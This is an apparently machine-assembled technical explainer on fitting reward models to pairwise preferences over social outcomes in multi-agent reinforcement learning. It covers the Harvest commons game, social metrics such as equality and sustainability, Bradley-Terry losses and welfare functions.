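# Learning reward models from pairwise preferences over social outcomes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

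## The problem and the parts of the method

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn together in the same environment. Each program's reward then depends on what the others do, and a group can end up with less reward even as all its members get better at earning it.

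One remedy is to replace the environment's reward with a learned one. A designer picks a social metric, a function that scores how well the group did over a whole run, such as the total harvest or how evenly it was shared. A preference oracle, in practice a few lines of code, compares two runs and returns the one with the better score. From these comparisons, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict a reward for each agent at each step, so that better runs have a higher total reward. The agents train on those predicted rewards.

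Direct evidence for the method is recent and limited. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP) and tested it in one game. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) fitted rewards to a ranking of runs by resilience, meaning how well the group maintained its collective well-being under a disruption. Most other relevant evidence comes from work with single agents.

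### Agents, policies and Markov games

An agent is a learner that receives an observation and picks an action at each time step. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the agent learns from sampled transitions: the state it was in, the action it took, the reward it received, and the state that followed. It doesn't need a description of how the environment works.

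The standard description of several agents in one environment is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each player. "Markov" means that the present state and actions settle those probabilities, so earlier history adds nothing. In a partially observable game each player sees only part of the state. Player $i$ tries to maximise its expected discounted reward,

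$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r^i_t\right],$$

where $r^i_t$ is its reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of the same reward now.

An episode is one complete run of the environment, including every agent's observations and actions. A trajectory is one agent's sequence of observations and actions in one episode. Caftory and colleagues use the words this way, but usage varies. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, for instance, call the record of the whole group a trajectory.

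### The Harvest game

The usual test case is Harvest, also called the Commons game, a gridworld in which agents move around and eat apples. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) set out its rules in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many uneaten apples are within two squares of its spot. The average regrowth times below are calculated from these odds, assuming the neighbouring apples stay where they are.

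| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can move, turn, stand still, or fire a beam that removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. Tagging an agent with the beam doesn't directly reward or penalize either agent, but both lose harvesting time, the target because it is removed and the shooter because it has to chase and aim.

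Suppose that eating a particular apple slows regrowth, so that the orchard produces three fewer apples later. A lone agent would gain one apple and lose three, so it does better to wait. With twelve agents who are equally likely to pick up any later apple, the eater still gains one but bears only a twelfth of the loss, a quarter of an apple. It ends up three quarters of an apple ahead, while the group as a whole loses two. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) explains more generally that self-interested agents tend to over-harvest because they capture only part of the benefit of good regrowth. Perolat and colleagues point out that one far-sighted agent cannot fix this by holding back, since it would forgo its own apples and still suffer from the others' over-harvesting.

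A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which actions that benefit each agent harm the group. A variant called HarvestPatch makes this conflict starker. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a version in which apples grow in separate patches, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. A group that always spares the last apple can keep harvesting indefinitely, but players benefit from sparing it only after the patch regrows, and only if all of them leave it alone.

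Perolat and colleagues checked that the problem comes from agents learning in a group, not from the learning algorithm. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. A group on a larger map did well at first, while its members still moved more or less at random. From about episode 900, they were so good at finding apples that they stripped the map. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training. In a recorded episode from that period, no apples were left by about step 500.

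The group's harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and ended slightly above its early level. The agents had learned to tag one another with a beam, which always kept some of them out of the game and left fewer to harvest. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. So selfish learning does not always empty the orchard, but a designer would probably not choose this way of preventing it. The recovery is also not dependable. Caftory and colleagues did not see it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a more recent learning algorithm.

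"Harvest" refers to a family of games, so apple counts from one version are a poor guide to those from another. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use two agents on an eight-by-eight grid, around one tree with 16 apples, while *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* uses a two-player game of 100 steps.

### Why a reward for the group is hard to write by hand

A designer who dislikes the outcome can change the reward, but turning a social goal into a reward is difficult. The reward must be given to one agent at each step for one action, while a goal such as equality concerns all the agents over a whole episode and can't be judged before the end.

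When an agent eats an apple at step 300, whether this makes the final shares more or less equal depends on what every agent has eaten so far, mostly outside its window, and on what they will all eat in the next 700 steps. The agent's current view and action are not enough to determine the effect. A designer can still guess at a local rule, such as a penalty for eating an apple that has no neighbours. This rule is sensible if the goal is a large total harvest and the regrowth odds are those in the table, but it does not address tagging, and a different regrowth rule could make it useless.

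Caftory and colleagues argue that hand-written group rewards build in assumptions about how individual acts add up to collective results, that agents exploit any error in those assumptions, and that designers must rebalance the reward terms for each new goal. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also consider it hard to specify a reward that balances individual and collective aims, especially under disruption. These claims are plausible, but they are supported more by argument than by evidence. Caftory and colleagues compared MARP with the plain reward of 1 per apple, but not with a carefully designed social reward such as inequity aversion, which penalises unequal payoffs.

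A cruder option is to reward every agent with the group's score when the episode ends. This reward matches the goal exactly, but with twelve agents and 1,000 steps, a single number is the only feedback on some 12,000 choices. The reward model is an attempt to solve this problem of credit assignment, which is working out which agent's actions, and which steps, produced a group outcome. The designer can already write the goal down, since the social metric is a formula. The model has to learn which local actions tend to go with a high score.

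### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn rewards from verdicts of the form "this episode was better than that one", one needs a link between rewards and verdicts. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its original form, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $x$ to item $y$ with probability $p_x/(p_x+p_y)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{s}$, the score $s$ can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

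$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_x-s_y)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, as in *RENEW* (2026). In reward learning, the score of an episode is the sum of its predicted rewards, $s_x = \sum_{(o,a)\in x}\hat r(o,a)$, where $o$ is an observation, $a$ is an action and $\hat r$ is the reward model.

If one episode scores 3 and another scores 2, then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the probability that the first is better is $20.1/27.5 \approx 0.73$. Scores of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Since each score is a sum of rewards, small differences per step add up. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, an average gap of 0.001 per step produces a score difference of 1, which is enough to give 0.73.

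The formula's probabilities were meant to describe judges who sometimes err. An oracle that compares two values of a metric does not make such errors, so here the formula serves only as a smooth function that a neural network can fit.

### From single agents to groups

By 2011, researchers were already training agents on human ratings and rankings, but on small problems and often with hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent trained on the model's predictions while more answers came in. People judged less than 1% of what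 the agent did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach behaviours, such as a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function.

In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the people with a synthetic oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. MARP's oracle is based on this one. The original oracle compared sums of per-step rewards, so a per-step reward that reproduced all its preferences was guaranteed to exist. Equality is not a sum over steps, so there may be no function of one agent's view and action that reproduces a ranking of episodes by equality. Short clips are also of little use here, because a two-second excerpt does not show whether the orchard survived.

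Work on groups of agents came later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they "initiate the study" of the subject, although Zhu and colleagues had published MAPT, a method that reconstructs a team's rewards from preferences, earlier the same year. Zhang and colleagues give each player its own preference between two records of the whole group's play. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, dropped the separate reward model and learned the agents' policies directly from the comparisons. They still counted only a few preference-based multi-agent studies.

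*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues against collecting preferences over the behavior of the whole team, because a person who has to judge many agents in different roles at once will tire and make mistakes. It adds that comparing agents within a team does not help when their roles differ. The paper therefore gives each agent its own teacher, and in its experiments this beat two methods that learn from team-level preferences. Those methods did worse partly because the experiments imitated an overloaded human by giving the team a random label whenever the preferences of its individual agents conflicted. A program that computes total harvest would not make such errors, so the result is weak evidence against a metric-based oracle.

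Most of this multi-agent work uses preferences to get a team to perform a task well. MARP and the resilience study use them to specify the kind of collective outcome desired in games where the agents' individual interests conflict with it.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Play. The agents act in the environment, each with its own policy and its own limited view, and the system stores the complete episode.
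2. Score. The social metric, written φ, turns the episode into one number. It has access to everything that happened to every agent.
3. Compare. The preference oracle takes two stored episodes and returns the one with the higher φ.
4. Fit. The reward model adjusts its predictions so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities agree with the verdicts. In MARP its input at each step is one agent's observation and action, never the whole map.
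5. Retrain. The agents update their policies to collect more of the predicted reward. They never see φ.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the single-agent procedure into four phases and treats scoring and comparing as one phase, in which a human or a program labels pairs. Separating them is useful when a metric produces the scores, because the scores show how much better one episode was than the other, not only which was better.

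The two main studies arrange the steps differently. Caftory and colleagues run them in a loop, so the reward model keeps receiving episodes from the policies it is shaping. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues run them in sequence, collecting episodes, ranking them, fitting a reward, and then training agents on it. Agents learn more easily from a fixed reward, but they may reach situations that none of the ranked episodes contained.

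## Choosing the social metric and building the oracle

The designer states the goal only in the social metric φ. The reward model and the agents get no other information about what makes an episode good, so the agents don't learn to pursue anything φ omits. Caftory and colleagues use four metrics, all from Perolat and colleagues' work on Harvest.

### Four metrics for Harvest

Let $N$ be the number of agents, $T$ the number of steps in the episode, and $R^i$ the total environment reward of agent $i$, which in Harvest is the number of apples it ate. For a single episode, the metrics are

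$$\text{Efficiency: } U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i \qquad\quad \text{Equality: } E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

$$\text{Sustainability: } S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i \qquad\quad \text{Peace: } P = 1 - \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(o^i_t)$$

Here $t^i$ is the average time step at which agent $i$ eats an apple, and $I(o^i_t)$ is 1 if agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ because another agent tagged it, and 0 otherwise.

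Efficiency is the number of apples eaten per step. It doesn't depend on who eats them, so one agent eating 30 apples counts the same as three agents eating 10 each.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality computed from the gaps between all pairs of agents. It doesn't depend on how much there was to share. When one agent takes everything, equality reaches its lowest value of $1/N$, which is 0.33 for three agents and 0.2 for the five in MARP's experiments.

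Sustainability measures how late in an episode the agents harvest apples. Over 1,000 steps, a group that eats at a steady rate scores about 500, and one that strips the orchard by step 300 scores about 150. But a group that waits until step 900 and then strips the orchard scores about 950, so the metric rewards delay whether or not any apples survive. It also gives every agent equal weight, however little that agent ate.

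Peace is the share of time that agents spend in the game rather than in time-out. Agents that stand still and collect nothing score a perfect 1, and a beam that misses doesn't lower the score. With twelve agents, 1,000 steps and time-outs of 25 steps, each hit lowers the score by only about 0.002.

An example with three agents shows what can go wrong when equality is the whole goal.

| Returns | Total | Equality | Total × equality |
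|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (30, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.33 | 10 |
| (12, 10, 11) | 33 | 0.96 | 31.7 |

In the last row, the gaps between agents are 2, 1 and 1. The formula counts each pair twice, which gives 8, and divides by $2 \times 3 \times 33 = 198$, so equality is $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$. An oracle that compares only equality prefers (1, 1, 1) to (12, 10, 11), even though every agent gets at least nine fewer apples in the first outcome. Multiplying equality by the total return reverses this preference.

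### Combining metrics

Caftory and colleagues multiply efficiency by equality, sustainability or peace to build composite goals. For each goal, they change only the formula in the oracle, but they have to train a new reward model. The section on training covers how the agents did on these goals.

A product looks neutral, but it contains a definite view of how much equality is worth. Multiplying out the formulas gives

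$$\Big(\sum_i R^i\Big) E = \sum_i R^i - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\sum_j |R^i - R^j|.$$

For three agents, this equals $\tfrac{5}{3}$ of the smallest return, plus the middle one, plus $\tfrac{1}{3}$ of the largest. An extra apple for the poorest agent counts five times as much as one for the richest, as long as it doesn't change the agents' ranking. With $N$ agents the ratio is $2N-1$, which is 9 for five agents and 23 for twelve, so a designer who likes the goal for a small group may not like it for a large one.

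The alternative is a weighted sum, such as $U + wE$. The designer has to choose $w$, and a sensible value depends on the units, since equality never exceeds 1 while sustainability can run into the hundreds. A product needs no weight because multiplying one factor by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. However, the factor that varies most in relative terms tends to determine the ranking. A group that harvests 100 apples with a peace score of 0.8, meaning its members spend a fifth of their time out of the game, ranks above a completely peaceful group that harvests 79. A designer who finds that unacceptable can raise peace to a higher power or rule out episodes below some minimum level of peace.

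### Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare

Economists have long studied how to turn several people's gains into one score. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a family of such welfare functions with a single parameter α. If $v_1,\dots,v_M$ are the positive values that $M$ parties receive, then

$$W_\alpha(v) = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

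At $\alpha = 1$ this is the average, or utilitarian welfare. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the smallest value, or egalitarian welfare. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more weight to whoever has least.

The three functions can disagree completely about the same episodes:

| Returns | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian | Total × equality |
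|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 6, 3) | 13 | 8.1 | 3 | 21 |
| (12, 11, 7) | 10 | 9.7 | 7 | 26.7 |
| (8, 8, 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Utilitarian welfare is highest in the first row, Nash welfare in the second and egalitarian welfare in the third. The product of total and equality is also highest in the second row, but it is lowest in a different row from Nash welfare.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tried to settle the choice with axioms. They wanted a measure that rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, doesn't depend on the agents' names, and varies continuously. They also required the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each agent's returns under the two. They proved that, if every state has at least four actions, Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms, up to transformations that preserve the ranking. Egalitarian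 welfare fails the first axiom because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst off. It also fails the ratio axiom, as does generalized Gini welfare, which sorts agents by return and gives the poorer ones more weight. The Gini family includes the product of total and equality.

The choice of metric depends mostly on the ratio axiom, which is less compelling in Harvest than elsewhere. The axiom makes sense when agents' rewards are in different units, because doubling one agent's scale should not change which outcome is preferred. In Harvest, every agent's reward counts apples, so comparing amounts directly is reasonable and a designer can consistently reject the axiom.

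Nash welfare has practical drawbacks too. If one agent has nothing, the score is zero, so (30, 30, 0) ties with (1, 1, 0). The score also depends on where zero is set. If every agent in the table above received 10 more apples, Nash welfare would rank the first row above the second. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to keep all values positive and acknowledge that a different constant may select a different policy.

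These two papers apply welfare functions to each party's average outcome under a policy, whereas an oracle scores one episode at a time. The difference matters for groups that take turns. If three agents take turns getting all 30 apples, one agent per episode, their long-run averages are equal, but an equality oracle gives every episode the minimum score of 0.33.

### A metric built for shocks

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues measure cooperative resilience by comparing the group's performance under a disruption with its performance in an undisturbed baseline.

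1. Record several indicators over time, both with and without the disruption. The indicators are each agent's cumulative consumption, the number of apples available, the Gini index of consumption, and a hunger index based on the delay between one apple and the next. With two agents this makes five curves.
2. Divide each disrupted curve $I_k^{\text{dis}}(t)$ by its baseline $I_k^{\text{base}}(t)$. A ratio of 1 means that the disruption made no difference.
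3. Find the step $t_d$ when the disruption starts, the step $t_f$ when performance is worst, and the step $t_r$ when recovery ends. Then integrate the ratio over the decline and over the recovery:

$$FP_k = \int_{t_d}^{t_f} \frac{I_k^{\text{dis}}(t)}{I_k^{\text{base}}(t)}\,dt, \qquad RP_k = \int_{t_f}^{t_r} \frac{I_k^{\text{dis}}(t)}{I_k^{\text{base}}(t)}\,dt.$$

4. Combine the two phases into a score for the indicator, where $\Delta t_f = t_f - t_d$ and $\Delta t_r = t_r - t_f$:

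$$\rho_k = \frac{t_d + FP_k\,\Delta t_f + RP_k\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}.$$

5. Take the harmonic mean of the $K$ scores, $\rho = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{\rho_k}\right)^{-1}$.

The harmonic mean stops high scores on some indicators from hiding a low score on another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.48. The harmonic mean is the welfare function above with $\alpha = -1$, applied to indicators instead of agents.

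The printed formula in step 4 mistakenly multiplies each integral by the length of the phase, although the integral already grows with that length. Suppose the disruption starts at step 100, the low point is at 120 and recovery ends at 150. If the disruption has no effect, all ratios are 1 and the score should be 1, but the formula gives $(100 + 20\cdot 20 + 30\cdot 30)/150 \approx 9.3$. A longer recovery can also raise the score. Replacing each integral with the average ratio over its phase corrects this. In the same example, averages of 0.7 during the decline and 0.8 during the recovery would give a score of $(100 + 14 + 24)/150 = 0.92$.

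The corrected score still needs care in three other respects. It counts the time before the disruption as perfect, so a total collapse at step 100 still scores 0.67 in this example, and scores are comparable only if the disruptions start at the same time. High values of the Gini and hunger indices are bad, so a designer has to invert them before taking ratios. Because the score is relative to a baseline, a group that harvests little in both runs can look as resilient as one that harvests a lot. Resilience would therefore need a companion metric, as equality does.

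### The oracle, ties and undefined scores

Once φ is fixed, the oracle takes two episodes $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ and returns 1 if $\phi(\omega_1) > \phi(\omega_2)$ and 0 otherwise. Caftory and colleagues also define an oracle for trajectories, which takes one agent's trajectory from each episode but still compares the two episodes rather than how the two agents did.

By this definition a tie returns 0, which would count as a win for the second episode. Caftory and colleagues discard ties, which they found to be rare. Ties could be common with other metrics or at other stages of training. Once a group stops tagging, every episode has a peace score of exactly 1, and under Nash or egalitarian welfare all episodes in which some agent eats nothing tie at zero. Keeping ties with a label of 0.5 trains the reward model to give both episodes similar totals, while discarding them provides no training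 signal about such pairs.

Equality is undefined if nobody eats, because the formula divides zero by zero. In floating-point arithmetic the result is NaN, and any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so the oracle would pick whichever episode came second. A common fix, adding a tiny constant to the denominator, is worse, because it gives an episode where nobody eats a perfect equality of 1. If the goal is total times equality, its natural value here is 0, because the total is zero and equality never exceeds 1. Sustainability is also undefined for any agent that eats nothing, and leaving that agent out of the average would hide that it starved. Games with penalties need a different measure of equality, because this one gives returns of (5, −4, 0) a score of −5.

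A metric-based oracle applies its metric to each episode without error, but its labels are still noisy evidence about behaviour because the same policies produce different harvests from one episode to the next. A worse group will therefore sometimes win a comparison by luck. More comparisons can average out this noise, but they can't correct a metric that measures the wrong thing.

### Language models, people and agents as judges

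Writing the social metric as a formula requires the designer to know exactly what to measure. Caftory and colleagues accept that a fixed metric may not suffice when goals are vague, contested or changing. A judge who can watch two episodes and say which is better removes the need for a formula but introduces other errors.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, used a language model to judge individual steps by agents in cooperative teams, rather than whole episodes. For each agent, they described the situation before and after a step from that agent's point of view and asked the model whether the agent's action had helped the team. They argue that it is hard to give a single verdict on the group when one agent helps and another does harm. In this setup, the language model does much of the credit assignment that MARP leaves to the reward model.

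Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question. To reduce the effect on training, Lin and colleagues fit a score to each situation with the Bradley-Terry formula and reward an agent for the change in score from one step to the next. If the model's answers conflict, the two scores end up close together and the reward is near zero, so the agent gets little guidance instead of wrong guidance. This does not help with errors that the model makes consistently. They report that agents learned faster and earned more reward than with standard methods, even with smaller, less accurate language models. But their prompt tells the model to assume that teammates will act as well as possible. This is reasonable in a team with a common goal but doubtful in Harvest, where the other agents may take all the apples.

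When people judge the pairs, labeling effort becomes the main constraint. MARP's reward model trains on batches of 64 pairs and takes 50 training steps for every 1,000 steps of play. A program can label that many pairs with almost no effort, but a person would have to watch both episodes in each pair. People also usually report only which episode is better, so the designer would have to ask separately for the size of the gap, which MARP uses to weight its comparisons.

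The agents could also be the judges, each reporting which episode it prefers. Their answers would reflect their own interests, and the designer would have to decide how to combine them, as with human judges who disagree.

### What happens when judges disagree

The easy option is to put all the comparisons into one dataset and fit one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this does. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another one:

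$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b),$$

where $A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any option. A neural network that adds up rewards over steps won't meet these conditions exactly, so for reward models of the MARP kind the result is a guide and not a guarantee.

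Borda counts don't measure how much each judge cares. Suppose five agents judge by their own harvest and compare returns of (11, 11, 11, 11, 0) with (10, 10, 10, 10, 20). Four of them prefer the first outcome, by one apple each, so the pooled reward model scores it higher. Yet the second has a larger total, a larger minimum, higher Nash welfare and greater equality. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when disagreement follows the same random distribution for every option.

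The result also depends on which other options are in the dataset. Suppose three judges rank three episodes $a, b, c$ from best to worst, and two judges rank them $b, c, a$. A majority prefers $a$ to $b$, but the fitted model ranks $b$ first because its win probabilities sum to 1.4 (0.4 against $a$ and 1 against $c$), while those of $a$ sum to 1.2 (0.6 against each of the others). Removing $c$ from the data would put $a$ first. In a training loop where new policies keep adding episodes, the model's ranking of existing episodes could change even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

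The same example shows why judges might lie. If the three who like $a$ best falsely rank $b$ last, the sum for $b$ falls to 0.8 and $a$ wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport.

None of this affects an oracle with a single metric, because its verdicts are always consistent. It does affect a designer who wants both efficiency and equality and labels half of the pairs by each. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a comparable mixture with chatbot responses, half of them compared for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on harmlessness alone preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the mixture. Combining the goals inside φ, where the trade-off is visible, is safer than mixing verdicts from different metrics.

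### Keeping the judges apart

If the data records who made each comparison, a designer can fit a separate reward for each judge or group and combine the rewards with an explicit welfare function. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two groups of equal size. One values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled data every pair splits evenly, so the compromise B looks no better than the extremes. With separate rewards, B is the best option under both Nash and egalitarian welfare. All three options still tie under utilitarian welfare, so separate rewards help only if the welfare function accounts for how benefits are distributed.

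Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that finds the groups itself. It assumes that members of a society agree on what values such as safety or comfort mean but weight them differently. Each judge compares pairs of trajectories once for each value and once overall, with a label of 0.5 for indifference. The method learns one reward for each value, clusters judges with similar weights, and trains a policy for each cluster. It keeps collecting comparisons of new behaviour as the policies improve.

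They tested it in two small simulated environments. In one, a firefighter balances following professional best practice against saving lives by any means, and 15 simulated judges weigh these values in five different ways. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, and 28 simulated judges weigh these values in 14 different ways. Each judge supplied 200 overall comparisons and 200 for each value. The experimenters kept half of the comparisons for testing and ran each method ten times.

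On the test comparisons, the clusters reproduced 96.8% of the judges' overall preferences in the firefighter environment and 90.8% in the car environment. An existing method that does not cluster during training reached 92.2% and 89.0%. The new method usually found four of the five firefighter groups. It grouped the 14 kinds of car judge into four to six clusters, merging many judges whose weights differed.

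A reward model can predict most preferences correctly and still be a poor reward to train on. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested a version of the method that learned only from the initial comparisons, with no questions about new behaviour. In the firefighter environment, it matched 91.5% of the preferences, but its policies scored 0 on hypervolume, which grows as a set of policies achieves better combinations of the values. The full method scored 38.8, and training on the true rewards scored 40.5.

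The judges in this study were programs. The experimenters chose their weights and built in a shared understanding of each value. Only one agent acted in each environment. The study does not test judges who are also players with a stake in the episodes they judge.

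## Fitting the reward model to ranked episodes

The reward model is trained to assign a reward to each step so that the episode totals agree with the oracle's rankings. The oracle ranks only whole episodes, so the credit an action gets comes from how often it occurs in better and worse ones.

### The loss for one comparison

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two sides of a comparison, and let the label $\mu$ be 1 if $x$ is better and 0 if $y$ is. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two sums of predicted rewards, $s_x$ and $s_y$, into a probability $P$ that $x$ is better. The loss compares $P$ with the label:

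$$L=-\mu\log P-(1-\mu)\log(1-P).$$

The loss $L$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigned the actual verdict a low probability. If $x$ won, the loss simplifies to $\log(1+e^{-(s_x-s_y)})$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over many pairs. MARP also weights each pair by its performance gap, as described in the next section.

| Winner's score minus loser's | Probability given to the verdict | Loss | Remaining push |
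|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last column is one minus the probability, and it measures how strongly the pair still changes the rewards. Differentiating the loss shows where that push goes. If $n_x(o,a)$ is the number of times that observation $o$ and action $a$ occur together in $x$, then

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(o,a)}=(\mu-P)\,\big(n_x(o,a)-n_y(o,a)\big).$$

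Suppose agents fire the beam 10 times in the winning episode and 40 times in the losing one, always in the same situation, and the model initially gives each episode a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The push on the reward for firing is then $0.5\times(10-40)=-15$. An action that is equally common in both episodes gets no push. The update depends only on correlation, so a harmless habit that is more common in winning episodes also gains reward. More varied episodes can remove such coincidences.

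### One network for all agents

MARP uses a single reward network for its five agents. A convolutional network extracts 128 features from one agent's view of the map. The reward network joins these features to a code for the agent's action and passes the result through a layer of 128 units to produce a single number, the predicted reward.

The reward model's input doesn't include the agent's identity, its harvest so far, or what the other agents see. Two agents who see the same thing and take the same action therefore get the same reward, even if one has eaten ten times as much as the other. Sharing one network lets every agent's experience train the same function. This approach suits Harvest, where all agents have the same abilities, better than a team with distinct roles. Caftory and colleagues leave separate reward models for each agent to future work.

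### Joint-episode and local-trajectory training

Joint-episode training compares the steps of all agents in each episode, so $s_x$ is a total for the group. Local-trajectory training compares one agent's trajectory from each episode, using the preference between the whole episodes as the label. Both use the same network, which still takes one observation and action at a time.

Caftory and colleagues illustrate the two methods with a pair of episodes that differ in how agents treat lone apples, which have no neighbours. In the worse episode the agents eat them, and in the better one they don't. Both methods then lower the reward for eating a lone apple. The example is easy because all agents in an episode behave alike. A mixed group is harder:

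| Agent | Lone apples eaten, better episode | Lone apples eaten, worse episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 14 |

Suppose the model can only set a penalty $k$ for eating a lone apple and gives everything else a reward of 0. Under joint-episode training, the better episode scores $8k$ higher than the worse one, so raising $k$ always reduces the loss.

Local-trajectory training compares each agent's two trajectories with each other. For agents 1 and 2, the better-labelled trajectory leads by $6k$. But agent 3 was greedy in the better episode and restrained in the worse one, so its greedy trajectory carries the better label. That trajectory trails by $4k$, so this comparison pushes the penalty down.

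Both methods start with the same push on the penalty $k$. At $k=0$, every probability is 0.5, so the push is $0.5\times 8=4$ for the joint comparison and $0.5\times(6+6-4)=4$ for the three local ones together. As $k$ grows, the two correct local comparisons push less because the model already predicts them, while the misleading one pushes back harder because the model gives it a lower probability. These pushes balance at about $k=0.2$, where the model gives each correct verdict a probability of 0.77 and the misleading one 0.31. Joint-episode training on this pair of episodes alone has no balance point, so $k$ keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

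So the wrong label weakens the training signal in this example but doesn't reverse it. The signal would reverse if greed were more common in the better episodes. This can happen when four restrained agents keep the orchard full, because a fifth can then strip one patch after another, whereas a group of greedy agents soon runs out of food. Stripping patches would then be more frequent in good episodes than in bad ones, and both methods would reward it.

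Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that local-trajectory labels are coarse and noisy. They expect the problem to be milder in their experiments because agents that share a reward model tend to learn similar policies. Neither method did consistently better on the social metrics over five runs, although they learned different rewards, as the section after next describes.

### How long sums affect training

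For one agent's trajectory of 1,000 steps, an average reward difference of 0.001 per step gives the probability of 0.73 calculated earlier. If five agents each have that average difference, the joint-episode scores differ by 5 and the probability is 0.993. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference falls from 0.27 to 0.007, about a fortieth of its earlier value. The reward model therefore almost stops learning from a pair at a much smaller reward difference per step when it is trained on joint episodes than when it is trained on local trajectories.

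Long sums can also cause problems at the start of training. If an untrained network's predictions differ by 0.01 per step on average between two episodes, the five-agent totals differ by 50. The model then assigns a probability of almost 1 to one episode being preferred. If that prediction is wrong, the loss is about 50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each episode a probability of 0.5.

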